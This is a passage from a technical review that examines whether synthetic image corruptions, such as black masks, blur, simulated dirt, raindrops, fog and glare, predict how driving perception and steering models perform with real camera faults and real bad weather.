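The size of the spot then determines whether it hides anything completely. For opaque round spots on the same window, the geometry gives these values:

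| Width of the spot | Width of a hard-edged mask for it | Width of its actual shadow | Light lost at the darkest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 46 pixels | 230 pixels | 6% |
| 1 mm | 92 pixels | 275 pixels | 25% |
| 4 mm | 367 pixels | 550 pixels | 100% |

A black mask is a poor match for the small spots. It hides a car's brake light completely, whereas a real speck would slightly dim a wide area. The mask is closer for the 4 mm spot, whose real shadow has a completely dark core about 180 pixels across, but it replaces the shadow's gradual border with a high-contrast outline that the lens would never produce.

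The spot's distance from the aperture matters as much as its size. The edge of the same spot would be about 60 pixels wide on glass 60 mm from the aperture, and over 700 pixels wide on a lens surface only 5 mm away. Dust on the image sensor has a different effect because it sits behind the lens. According to *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), the darkness and shape of the spot depend mainly on the aperture, the focal length and the distance between the dust and the sensor.

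Softening the edge of the mask fixes only part of the problem, because dirt also adds light. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) describes two effects of an obstruction close to the lens. It blocks some of the light from the scene, and it scatters or reflects light from elsewhere into the camera. A better formula therefore has two separate parts:

$$I' = I\odot(1-A) + B$$

$A$ is the fraction of light that the dirt blocks at each pixel, and $B$ is the light it adds. For dirt very close to the lens, both vary smoothly across the picture. $A$ depends on the dirt and the optics, while $B$ also depends on the lighting. A film of dried mud can look like a bright haze when the sun is low in front of the car and be barely noticeable ten minutes later in the shade, so no single fill value $c$ can represent both appearances.

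### Raindrops bend light, and dirt stays where it is

A raindrop on glass is mostly transparent and acts as a wide-angle lens, forming a small, upside-down picture of the scene with the sky at the bottom. A camera focused on the road blurs that picture into a patch whose colour comes from a large part of the scene. In daylight, a drop in front of dark asphalt can be brighter than the asphalt around it because some of its light comes from the sky. At night, a drop can glow red even when there is no brake light directly behind it.

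A rectangular mask hides information from the planner, while a raindrop can also add false information. A model that handles masks well by treating black areas as unknown might still brake for a red glow in a raindrop, and a test with rectangular masks wouldn't reveal this.

For models that receive several frames, it also matters whether the blocked area moves between frames. If a mask covers a random 20% of the image and changes position in every frame, a given part of a still scene has only a 0.16% chance (0.2 to the fourth power) of being hidden in four frames in a row, so a model that combines the frames can recover nearly everything. Dirt covers the same part of the image in all four frames. The car's movement brings some objects out from behind the dirt, but this helps least with an object straight ahead, which stays at nearly the same place in the image as the car approaches.

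The dark core of the 4 mm spot is 0.1 radians wide, enough to hide a car 1.8 m wide until it is about 18 m away. At 50 km/h, that leaves 1.3 seconds. The border of the shadow would also darken the area around the core, though a second camera might still see the car.

In a closed-loop test, a mask that jumps between frames can also disrupt steering less than a fixed spot, even if the model uses one frame at a time. If the mask causes a small steering error to the left in one frame and to the right in the next, the errors partly cancel. A fixed spot may push the steering the same way for minutes.

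Rain on a windscreen is between a fixed mask and a random one, since drops stay for a while, run together and disappear when the wiper passes. Testers therefore have to control how each part of a simulated fault changes over time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces software that adds faults to sensor recordings and controls these changes with two kinds of random seed. One fixes the pattern for a whole burst of frames, and the other changes the parts that should vary from frame to frame. The software records both so that other researchers can recreate every image.

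### Imitations that go beyond the rectangle

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, an altered version of a widely used collection of city drives recorded with six cameras. It contains four kinds of camera occlusion:

- **Dirt.** The software adds three layers of randomly placed, scaled and rotated patches, which are stronger where the image is bright.
- **Water blur.** It smears the whole image in one direction and then blends in a layer of droplet shapes.
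- **Scratches.** It lays a picture of scratches over the image, using the transparency stored in that picture.
- **Soiling patterns.** It takes the outlines of soiled areas from WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye driving images, softens them with a Gaussian filter and blurs the scene inside them.

The soiling patterns have the most realistic outlines, and the filters are up to 251 pixels wide, so the softest edges are similar in width to the 180-pixel edge calculated above. But the software fills the outlines with a blurred copy of the scene, which looks more like condensation than mud. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a haze from fog, mist or humidity. The water blur is meant to imitate refraction, but it only mixes pixels along a line, so it cannot put an inverted sky in front of the road as a raindrop can.

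Kumar and colleagues used the structural similarity index to measure how much each occlusion changed the images. The index compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, and equals 1 for identical pictures. It fell by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels of dirt, by 0.34 for scratches and by only 0.07 for the soiling patterns. By this measure, one test of "lens contamination" can change the image twelve times as much as another. The levels also aren't evenly spaced. For water blur, doubling the opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the fall in the index only from 0.28 to 0.29, but the next step increased it to 0.45.

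Three perception models did worse on the occluded data. Scores fell from 47.4 to 34.3 for a model that marks vehicles on an overhead map, from 70.9 to 60.1 for one that marks road features, and from 56.6 to 48.6 for an object detector. Kumar and colleagues report one score per model for all the occluded data, so it is unclear whether the opaque patches or the thin haze caused the drops. They checked the realism of the images by eye and say that synthetic occlusions only approximate real ones.

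*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* uses ellipses filled with a blurred copy of the scene, so the right colours remain in roughly the right places, as they would behind a smear of grease. But the mask contains only zeros and ones, so each ellipse still has a hard edge.

The study tested five models that answer written questions about driving scenes. On 1,117 questions about objects seen by several cameras, the ellipses changed the accuracy of four models by less than two percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B went from 42.1% correct to 40.9%, Gemma4-E4B from 38.0% to 36.3%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 44.5% to 44.7%. DriveFusionQA-4B, which its developers trained for driving questions, rose from 35.3% to 37.2%. Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, fell further, from 50.0% to 43.6%.

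Simulated glare did more harm to three of the five. It reduced Qwen's score to 29.5%, Gemma's to 29.8% and LLaVA's to 37.2%. The recipe for it is simple. The software picks a random centre and adds a round patch of light that fades outwards:

$$I' = \mathrm{clip}\left(I + 255\,\alpha\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2r^2}\right),\,0,\,255\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre in pixels, $r$ is between 150 and 300 pixels, and $\alpha$ is between 1.0 and 1.5. The clip function limits each value to the range an image can store. At the mildest setting, the glare turns every mid-grey pixel within about 180 pixels of the centre completely white. At the strongest setting, that radius is about 450 pixels. The glare acts like a large white mask with a soft edge, and the white area removes the information under it just as a black rectangle does.

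This may explain why glare was worse than the ellipses, which keep the coarse shapes and colours. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the glare could also cover a larger area. Under glare, Qwen's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. Its accuracy fell by about as much, which suggests that it remained nearly as confident as before.

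In the same study, the ellipses changed no model's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests. Many such questions depend on knowing the rules of the road, so a model may be able to answer them without seeing much of the image. Stable accuracy under occlusion is therefore weak evidence of robust vision unless the task requires the hidden part of the image.

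### Camera faults that do look like a rectangle

There are real faults for which a rectangle is a good imitation, and they mostly occur in the electronics rather than on the glass. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through the parts of a front camera one by one and worked out how each could fail and what the picture would then look like. Engineers call this a failure mode and effects analysis. The following table groups most of their failures, adds the loss of part of a frame from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, and compares each with a mask:

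| Failure | Effect on the image | Does a rectangular mask resemble it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead camera, failed image processor, water in the electronics | No image | Yes, if the mask covers the whole frame and the car's software replaces a missing image with black |
| Shutter or iris stuck fully closed or open | All black or all white | Yes, with the right fill value |
| Part of the frame not transmitted | A block with straight edges is missing | Yes, if the software fills the gap with one colour |
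| Dead pixels or lines on the sensor | Black dots or thin lines | Yes, if the mask is one pixel wide |
| Dust on the sensor | Small, mostly round shadows in fixed places | Partly |
| Thick ice on the lens | Little or nothing of the scene visible | Partly, though ice lets in scattered light |
| Dirt or sand on the lens | Soft, partly transparent patches | No, except for the core of a large spot |
| Raindrops | Small patches of distorted scene | No |
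| Condensation | Halos and a paler image | No |
| Scratched or broken lens | Thin lines, or cracks that bend light | No |
| Flare from the sun or lamps | Coloured spots along a line | No |
| Poor focus or failed vibration control | Blur | No |
| Failed correction of noise, colour fringes or lens distortion | The whole image changes | No |

Even a transmission fault looks like a black rectangle only if the receiving software fills the missing rows with black. If the software keeps the old rows instead, the picture looks complete but part of it is out of date. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. In the extreme case, the camera freezes and the whole picture is out of date. A mask can't imitate this at all, because every pixel is still sharp and plausible.

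The faults that a rectangle imitates best tend to be the easiest to detect. Ceccarelli and Secci observe that software can readily detect an entirely black or white image, and that circuits in the camera can find and correct dead pixels. A thin film of dirt is harder to detect because the camera still produces a recognizable image. When a monitor detects that one camera has failed, the car can slow down or rely on the others. A test that feeds the planner black frames without warning may therefore be harsher than a real camera failure, which a monitor would normally catch.

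A failure analysis usually ranks failures by risk, which requires estimating how often each one occurs. Ceccarelli and Secci found no data good enough for credible ratings, so an overall score for camera faults would have the same weighting problem as ImageNet-C's overall score.

The researchers measured how much the simulated faults impair detection, using 130 settings and six car detectors. Four of the detectors use a single camera and found cars with an average precision of 86% to 89% on clean images. A scatter of 500 black pixels lowered the score of the worst-affected of these four by about 4 points. To imitate dirt, the researchers laid 36 pictures of dirty lenses over the images. This lowered the average scores by less than 3 points, although the worst dirt picture brought one detector down to 74%.

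One study simulated rain with five overlays of drops. A detector's score fell from 87% with the mildest overlay to 21% with the worst. A paper that used only one overlay could therefore have reported that rain on the lens is harmless or disastrous, depending on the overlay. The overlays also share a weakness with rectangles, because they cover the scene instead of distorting it as real drops do.

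Some faults that block none of the image lowered the detectors' scores more than most of the occlusions did. When the researchers added the colour fringes that a camera normally corrects, the four detectors scored between 23% and 56% at the lower level, even without added blur. The scoring rule may exaggerate this effect, because it counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, and colour fringes shift the apparent edges of objects. Even so, testing only occlusion would miss some of the faults that lowered these detectors' scores most.

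Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of their settings in a driving simulator, where a model steered using one front camera and a speed reading. The model, which its developers had trained on images with missing pixels, tolerated 200 dead pixels and a black vertical line fairly well. With a completely black image, it still finished some of the straight routes because it kept going forward and nothing was in the way.

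## Whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real weather

A few research groups have tested the same models on synthetic corruptions and on photographs of real bad weather. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how well the synthetic test predicts performance on the real photographs.

### Early evidence from ordinary photographs

The early evidence came from image classifiers and was mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. But *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that the methods that helped on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs collected for the study.

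These results are compatible. The natural changes that Taori and colleagues studied were mostly things like newly collected photographs, odd viewpoints and neighbouring video frames, which no ImageNet-C corruption is designed to imitate. Simulated blur is much more like real blur. Scores on a synthetic test may therefore predict performance in real conditions that damage images in a similar way, but be little help in predicting performance in other conditions. Neither study was about driving in bad weather, though.

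### Fifteen corruptions compared with real fog, rain, snow and night

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on segmentation models for street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The appendix lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image).

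The researchers took their real images from ACDC, a set of about 4,000 driving photographs divided evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. They made the synthetic images by applying the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

Each model then had an mIoU on real photographs and another on synthetic ones. The researchers measured how well the two agreed with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The following table gives their correlations, with two columns calculated from them:

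| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation | Shared variance | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Shared variance, the square of the correlation, is the proportion of the variation in models' real-weather scores that a linear fit to their synthetic scores accounts for. The last column assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and guessing would give 50%. Synthetic snow is a decent way to choose between two models for real snow, but synthetic fog is only slightly better than guessing.

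Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers therefore don't need to photograph bad weather. The result for the mean gives the first claim some support. Correlations based on two other accuracy measures were similar, between about 0.69 and 0.86, and each model's worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average did. The second claim goes too far, given the results for fog and night.

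Part of the high correlation for the mean may also have little to do with weather. The models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer networks tend to do better on any street scene. A model's score on clean images might therefore predict its ACDC score about as well, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

The weak correlations are uncertain too, because there were so few models. If the 26 listed models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog, and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Related designs tend to behave alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data are consistent with a fog test that is anywhere from useless to moderately good.

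Surprisingly, synthetic frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the scene, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, so there is little reason to expect it to imitate real fog better than frost does. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Similar model rankings under frost and fog would not prove that both make models fail in the same way. For this reason, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, keeps corruptions separate even when they rank the models similarly.

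The study does not settle whether scores on blur and occlusion predict performance in real weather. Its 15 corruptions include the four blurs in ImageNet-C's main set, but the researchers could not pair any of them with a real condition because ACDC has no category for a misted or badly focused camera. ACDC contains rain, but ImageNet-C's main set has no synthetic rain. The study did not test Gaussian blur or rectangular masks, so its 0.759 is not evidence that robustness to Gaussian blur predicts robustness to rain.

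### Why a good ranking may not predict a score

Even a perfect correlation would not tell a tester how badly a model will do in real fog. Suppose three models score 70, 65 and 60 on synthetic fog. If they score 69, 64 and 59 in real fog, the correlation is 1. If they score 40, 35 and 30, it is also 1. In general, the correlation is perfect whenever

$$R_i = a + b\,S_i$$

where $S_i$ is model $i$'s synthetic score, $R_i$ is its real score, and $b$ is any positive number. To predict the real score, a tester needs to know $a$ and $b$, which can only come from testing some models in real fog. With those in hand, the tester could estimate the score of a new model from its synthetic score alone, as long as the new model resembles the old ones and the fog is similar.

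How good the estimate would be depends on the correlation. If $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the real scores across models, the typical error of the prediction is

$$s_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Knowing a model's score on synthetic snow halves the uncertainty about its score in real snow ($r$ = 0.867). For fog, the reduction is only 6% ($r$ = 0.349).

The fall in a model's score is even harder to predict, because real bad-weather photographs usually differ from the clean ones in more than weather. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) tested a segmentation network trained on BDD100K. It scored 61.4% on BDD100K's validation images and 50.7% on ACDC's rain images. Some of that fall comes from rain, and some from different streets and a different camera. Researchers could in principle use ACDC to separate these effects, because each of its bad-weather photographs is paired with a fair-weather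 photograph of the same place. But as Assion and colleagues point out, the fair-weather photographs have no labels, so someone would have to label them before scoring a segmentation model on them.

### Newer comparisons in which the order changed

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), which shares two authors with the segmentation study, makes a similar comparison for software that works out a camera's path from its images while mapping the surroundings. Two of the three systems tested, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, are neural networks. The researchers corrupted one recorded drive in 115 ways and measured how far each estimated path strayed from the true one.

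Whether DPVO or DROID-SLAM had the smaller error depended on the kind of corruption. With 13 simple image effects, including defocus, motion and zoom blur, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons with effects that take the scene's depth into account, such as fog that thickens with distance, and in 14 of 15 with combined effects, such as fog plus a change in contrast. Someone who tested only with the simple effects would probably have picked DPVO for bad weather.

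The researchers then compared the combined effects with real drives from a dataset called 4Seasons:

| Real drive | Synthetic counterpart | Better in the synthetic test | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

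The two agree in two cases out of three, but guessing would do at least that well half the time. Each condition had only one real drive, each on a different route, and the order of the two networks changed with the route even in clean images, so the similar margins for rain may also be a coincidence. Thomas and colleagues say that errors in metres aren't comparable between routes.

The stronger finding is that two families of synthetic test can lead to opposite choices between systems. The effects that disagreed with the more careful simulations were the ones that use no depth information, a family that includes Gaussian blur.

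Higher severity did not always increase error either. Under the depth-aware rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 m at severity 1 to 87.9 m at severity 5. Testing at a single severity, as in the segmentation study, might therefore give a different result from testing at a nearby one.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It used driving videos with synthetic rain, snow, night and fog, and 572 clips recorded in the real conditions. Some models ranked differently on the two sets. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, under all four synthetic corruptions but lost to it under all four real conditions. Its synthetic lead was small, averaging about 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the corruption.

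Differences other than weather may explain this reversal. The synthetic clips came from a collection of accidents involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and software generated most of the questions. The real clips came from other datasets, and people wrote or revised the questions. One of the models may be better at one kind of footage or question. Still, a developer who relied on the synthetic scores would have chosen the model that did worse on the real clips.

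Making synthetic images look more like real weather doesn't establish that scores on them predict performance in it. The *CrowdCC* researchers used real photographs to set the strength of their synthetic rain and snow. Every severity has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on two measures of appearance for each kind of weather. This excludes unrealistically heavy rain, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether models rank the same way in real weather.

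### Simulated and recorded sensor problems

Researchers have studied absolute scores less than rankings. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a camera, a laser scanner and two radars around Beijing for about 700 km in the winter of 2023–24. They recorded snow, fog, strong light and blurred images as these occurred, and used existing software to add similar effects to recordings from clear conditions.

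One of the models they tested was SMOKE, which finds cars in a single camera image and estimates their 3D positions. The researchers trained one version on clean drives and another on the drives with real problems. The following table gives the average precision for cars. For the simulated conditions, it shows the range across three software packages. A fourth package gave the same score every time, apparently because it left the camera images unaltered.

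| Condition | Clean training, real test | Clean training, simulated test | Bad-weather training, real test | Bad-weather training, simulated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 23.3 | 19.5–25.7 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 22.0 | 14.2–16.5 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 21.5 | 18.9–20.0 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3–29.6 | 14.4 | 14.5–20.7 |

Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real score. For the version trained on clean drives, all three simulation packages met that standard in light snow, but none did in moderate snow, fog or blur. In fog, they predicted a score about three to four times the real one.

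A tester can't fix this by subtracting a constant, because for the version trained on real bad weather, the same simulated fog gave scores slightly below its score in real fog. More seriously, the simulated test would have led a developer to reject the version that was much better in real fog. Training on real bad weather raised the score in real fog from 7.9 to 21.5 but lowered it on every package's simulated fog. The same thing happened in moderate snow.

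The row for blur is one of the few comparisons between simulated and real blur in driving. The real blur came from mist or dust on the camera during large temperature changes on snowy days. The simulated blur is described in terms of heat, signal interference and compression, modelled as Gaussian noise. The simulation may have failed to predict the real score because it imitated a different fault.

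Part of each gap may come from the scenes, since the simulated images show different streets and traffic from the real ones. The dataset has only 151 sequences of about 20 seconds, and the table covers a single type of detector. The bad-weather version also had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same recording campaign as the real test. But the gap in fog is large, and the simulation made the detector look much safer than it was.

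### What training on synthetic weather can show

People often argue for synthetic weather on the grounds that training on it improves models in real weather. Assion and colleagues list such a gain as evidence that could support using synthetic data in a safety case, along with the data looking realistic and affecting neural networks much as real data does. The gains so far are mostly small, and their cause is often unclear.

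The plainest test is to train one model on clear images and another on the same images with synthetic fog, then try both in real fog. Mohamed and Huang did this with object detectors and 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings. They made one foggy copy with a visibility of 150 m throughout and another with five visibilities between 50 and 300 m. The scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100:

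| Training images | Synthetic fog, mixed visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m | 30.4 | 6.3 |
| Fog, 50–300 m | 31.2 | 5.9 |

Training on synthetic fog raised scores by about 6 points on synthetic fog but slightly lowered them on real fog, because the detectors had learned to handle the simulation. All the scores in real fog were very low, partly because the real photographs came from another region, so they are a poor basis for comparing the detectors. A repeat with a different dataset and fog method also showed no benefit, with a score of 6.0 for both kinds of training.

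Mohamed and Huang had more success when they trained a detector on synthetic fog first and then on real foggy images. A detector trained only on the real images scored 25.5. Training first on mixed synthetic fog, added to images from the smaller KITTI driving dataset, raised the score to 27.2, the 1.67-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. With the much larger Waymo dataset, the best gain was 0.57 points, and training on synthetic fog first lowered the score unless they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold.

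The results don't show that the fog caused these gains. They include no detector first trained on the same driving images without fog, so some or all of the benefit could come from training on more images of streets and cars. The detector that gained 1.67 points also had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between repeated runs.

In a study by He and colleagues, training on their synthetic videos produced a larger improvement, raising the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%. But the synthetic and real clips have the same three levels of question, so the model may have improved partly through practice with the questions.

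The results for A-BDD show most clearly how a gain can mislead. The dataset contains 35 altered versions of 1,820 clear daytime photographs, with seven kinds of weather or lighting at five strengths. Assion and colleagues continued the training of the BDD100K network on each version separately and then tested it on ACDC's real rain, where it had started at 50.7%. These are some of the results:

| Images used for further training | mIoU on real rain, from weakest to strongest version |
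|---|---|
| Rain streaks under a grey sky | 51.7, 52.1, 51.4, 52.0, 51.6 |
| Streaks, wet road, drops on the lens and fog together | 50.8, 50.7, 49.9, 49.6, 48.4 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 51.2, 50.8, 50.9, 51.3, 50.7 |

The most complete imitation of rain helped least, and its stronger versions made performance worse. Simulated sunshine helped slightly even though sun glare doesn't resemble rain, so the improvement probably comes partly from extra training on varied images, whatever the variation is. A run on the 1,820 unaltered photographs would show how much, but the results don't include one.

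Even the best gain, 1.4 points, is probably an overestimate. The researchers trained each network for 30 rounds and reported its score from the round that did best on the same rain photographs used to measure the gain. Picking the highest of 30 scores tends to exaggerate the result.

Assion and colleagues found a way to predict which altered training sets would improve performance in real rain. They used a separate network to extract features from each altered set and from the real rain images, then measured the distance between the two sets of features. Networks trained on sets closer to real rain tended to score better in real rain, with a correlation of −0.77 between distance and score. This is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't predict how a given model will score in the rain.

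Similarity measured by a network can also be misleading. A classifier that the researchers trained to recognise the weather in real photographs labelled 46% of the mildest combined rain images as fog and only about 10% as rain.

If training on synthetic corruptions improves a model's performance in real weather, that is weaker evidence that the corruptions make a good test than a direct comparison of synthetic and real scores. Training can help by making the network rely less on fine texture, or simply by adding variety, even if the synthetic images don't cause the same failures as real weather. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that the test is bad either, since the model may already have learned all it can from that kind of image.

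A better check would record the same route in clear weather and in real fog of measured visibility. The tester would add synthetic fog of the same visibility to the clear recording, then run several models, none trained on the synthetic fog, on all three versions. Comparing how far each model's score falls in synthetic and in real fog would test whether the synthetic version predicts both the ranking of the models and the size of each drop. The same design would work for blur, with a camera deliberately misted or put out of focus.

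Such a test should also include planners, which none of these comparisons between synthetic and real conditions did. They scored segmentation, detection, camera position tracking, and question answering. A segmentation score can fall because a network confuses trees with buildings, which may not change the planned path. It can also stay almost the same when the network misses a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels but should make the car brake.

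## How altered images affect the driving itself

To find out whether an altered image changes the driving, a tester has to feed it to a planner, preferably one whose output moves a car. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a wide range of perturbations this way in two simulators. They also measured the effect of the same perturbations on a segmentation network, so their results show how well a segmentation score predicts a driving score.

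### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

The researchers found 38 types of perturbation in the literature and kept 32. They dropped the ones that can leave even a person unsure how to steer, such as rotating or mirroring the picture, and the ones that need a generative network. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, and the faster simulator needs a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Each remaining type had five levels of severity, the highest just short of making the scene unreadable to a person.

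The segmentation network was SegFormer, tested on rendered street scenes from the Virtual KITTI dataset. The driving network was DAVE-2, a small network that computes steering and throttle from a camera image. It drove ten roads in the Udacity simulator and ten in Donkey Car, which simulates a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. It drove each road at five levels of each perturbation, which made 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

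These are some of the results, averaged over the five levels:

| Perturbation | Segmentation score (mIoU) | Drives finished, Udacity | Drives finished, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.58 | 94% | 94% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Fog overlay | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow overlay | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Cutout (black rectangles) | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |
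| Splatter (black patches) | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Snow barely lowered the segmentation score, but it made the car fail 35 of its 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. Impulse noise ruined the segmentation but had almost no effect on whether the car arrived. Segmentation scores were nearly the same under Gaussian blur and the fog overlay, yet the car failed 3 drives under blur and 23 under fog.

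The rest of the data are similar. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between segmentation score and drives finished, calculated from the published averages, is 0.04 in Udacity and −0.31 in Donkey Car. The correlation between the two simulators is much higher, at 0.57. Picking the most dangerous perturbations by segmentation score would have worked no better than chance.

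Some of this mismatch comes from comparing two different networks on different scenes, and some from scores that measure different things. A few black patches barely change an average over all pixels, but DAVE-2 reduces the whole image to two numbers, and a patch can change both depending on where it is.

The share of drives finished is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't reflect how the car drove. Under Gaussian blur, the car finished nearly every drive in Udacity but weaved about four times as much within its lane as with clean images. Poisson noise, a kind of grain that cameras produce in low light, made the car drive about twice as fast. It still finished all 50 drives, in an average of 50 seconds instead of 97, for a perfect success rate.

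### Blur compared with the simulator's own weather

Udacity can also render fog, rain, snow and darkness as part of the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 again and tested it in this weather on a harder set of roads. They then fine-tuned it on perturbed images and repeated the test:

| Rendered weather | Drives finished before fine-tuning | Drives finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
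| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |

The paper describes 15 roads, but most of its percentages and failure counts fit 14. If there were 14, fog cut the number of roads finished from nine to two. The most striking improvement reported, from 5% to 85% under dark clouds, may be a misprint, since the paper lists seven failures, which would mean that 50% of 14 drives succeeded.

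The 94% under Gaussian blur and the 14% in rendered fog come from different roads and separately trained networks, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between blur and fog. The SegFormer results allow a fairer comparison because the network and scenes stayed the same. SegFormer scored 0.66 in clear weather, 0.37 in rendered fog and 0.39 in rendered rain. Gaussian blur lowered the score less, to 0.58 on average and 0.46 at the strongest level, which left the scene only just readable.

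A mild blur is therefore a poor test of fog for these networks. A car could finish almost every drive under mild blur and still fail on most roads in fog. A fog overlay is a better test, but its results also depend on its settings. SegFormer's score under the overlay ranged from 0.67 at one level to 0.29 at another.

After fine-tuning on perturbed images, the network improved in weather it had never driven in, though the weather was simulated in every test. The perturbed images came from two new roads, so the network learned from extra roads as well as from altered images, which may be why it also improved in clear weather. Fine-tuning a second network on clean images from the same roads would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include this comparison. The perturbations also included fog and snow overlays, so the gain in fog can't be attributed to blur or black rectangles.

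### The same kind of test on a real street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) report the closest check outside a simulator. They used a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre stretch of public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. A network similar to DAVE-2 steered the car at a fixed 20 km/h while software altered each camera frame before the network received it. The study covered 72 perturbations, 41 for the camera and 31 for a separate driving system that used laser scanners.

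For each perturbation, the researchers started at the strongest level and moved down only if the car failed. The car passed at the strongest level of Gaussian, defocus and motion blur. It failed at the top three levels of glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random, so different kinds of blur pose very different risks. The car also failed at the top three levels of black rectangles, and at the top two the steering swung so wildly that the drive couldn't begin.

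The study can't compare blur with a fog overlay on the road because the fog software took 288 milliseconds per frame, almost nine times the limit. The rain software was also too slow.

This study avoids one weakness of the simulator comparison because the image score and the driving score come from the same network. The researchers ran the network on 3,840 recorded frames and measured how much each perturbation changed the steering angle. This offline error had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, which makes it a useful but loose guide. None of the five settings with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest failure rates.

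That last result is weaker than it sounds. The total number of drives suggests one drive per setting, so each setting's failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and dozens tie for the highest. Individual cases are more convincing. High-pass filtering, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas, never produced a mean squared error above 0.10 on the recorded frames, but at full strength the car collided after 96% of the route. The error reached 0.37 with Gaussian blur and 1.88 with simulated raindrops, yet the car completed the route with either one at full strength.

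Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested the car in real conditions, with three drives in each. They also tested a second version of the network, trained on the original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each:

| Real condition | Original network | Trained on perturbed copies too |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 finished | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
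| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun and glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network passed the tests with the strongest simulated raindrops and with the strongest Gaussian blur, but it failed every drive with real raindrops. Synthetic glare and black rectangles predicted real failures better. The network failed at the top three levels of each, and it also failed every drive in real glare and with real mud.

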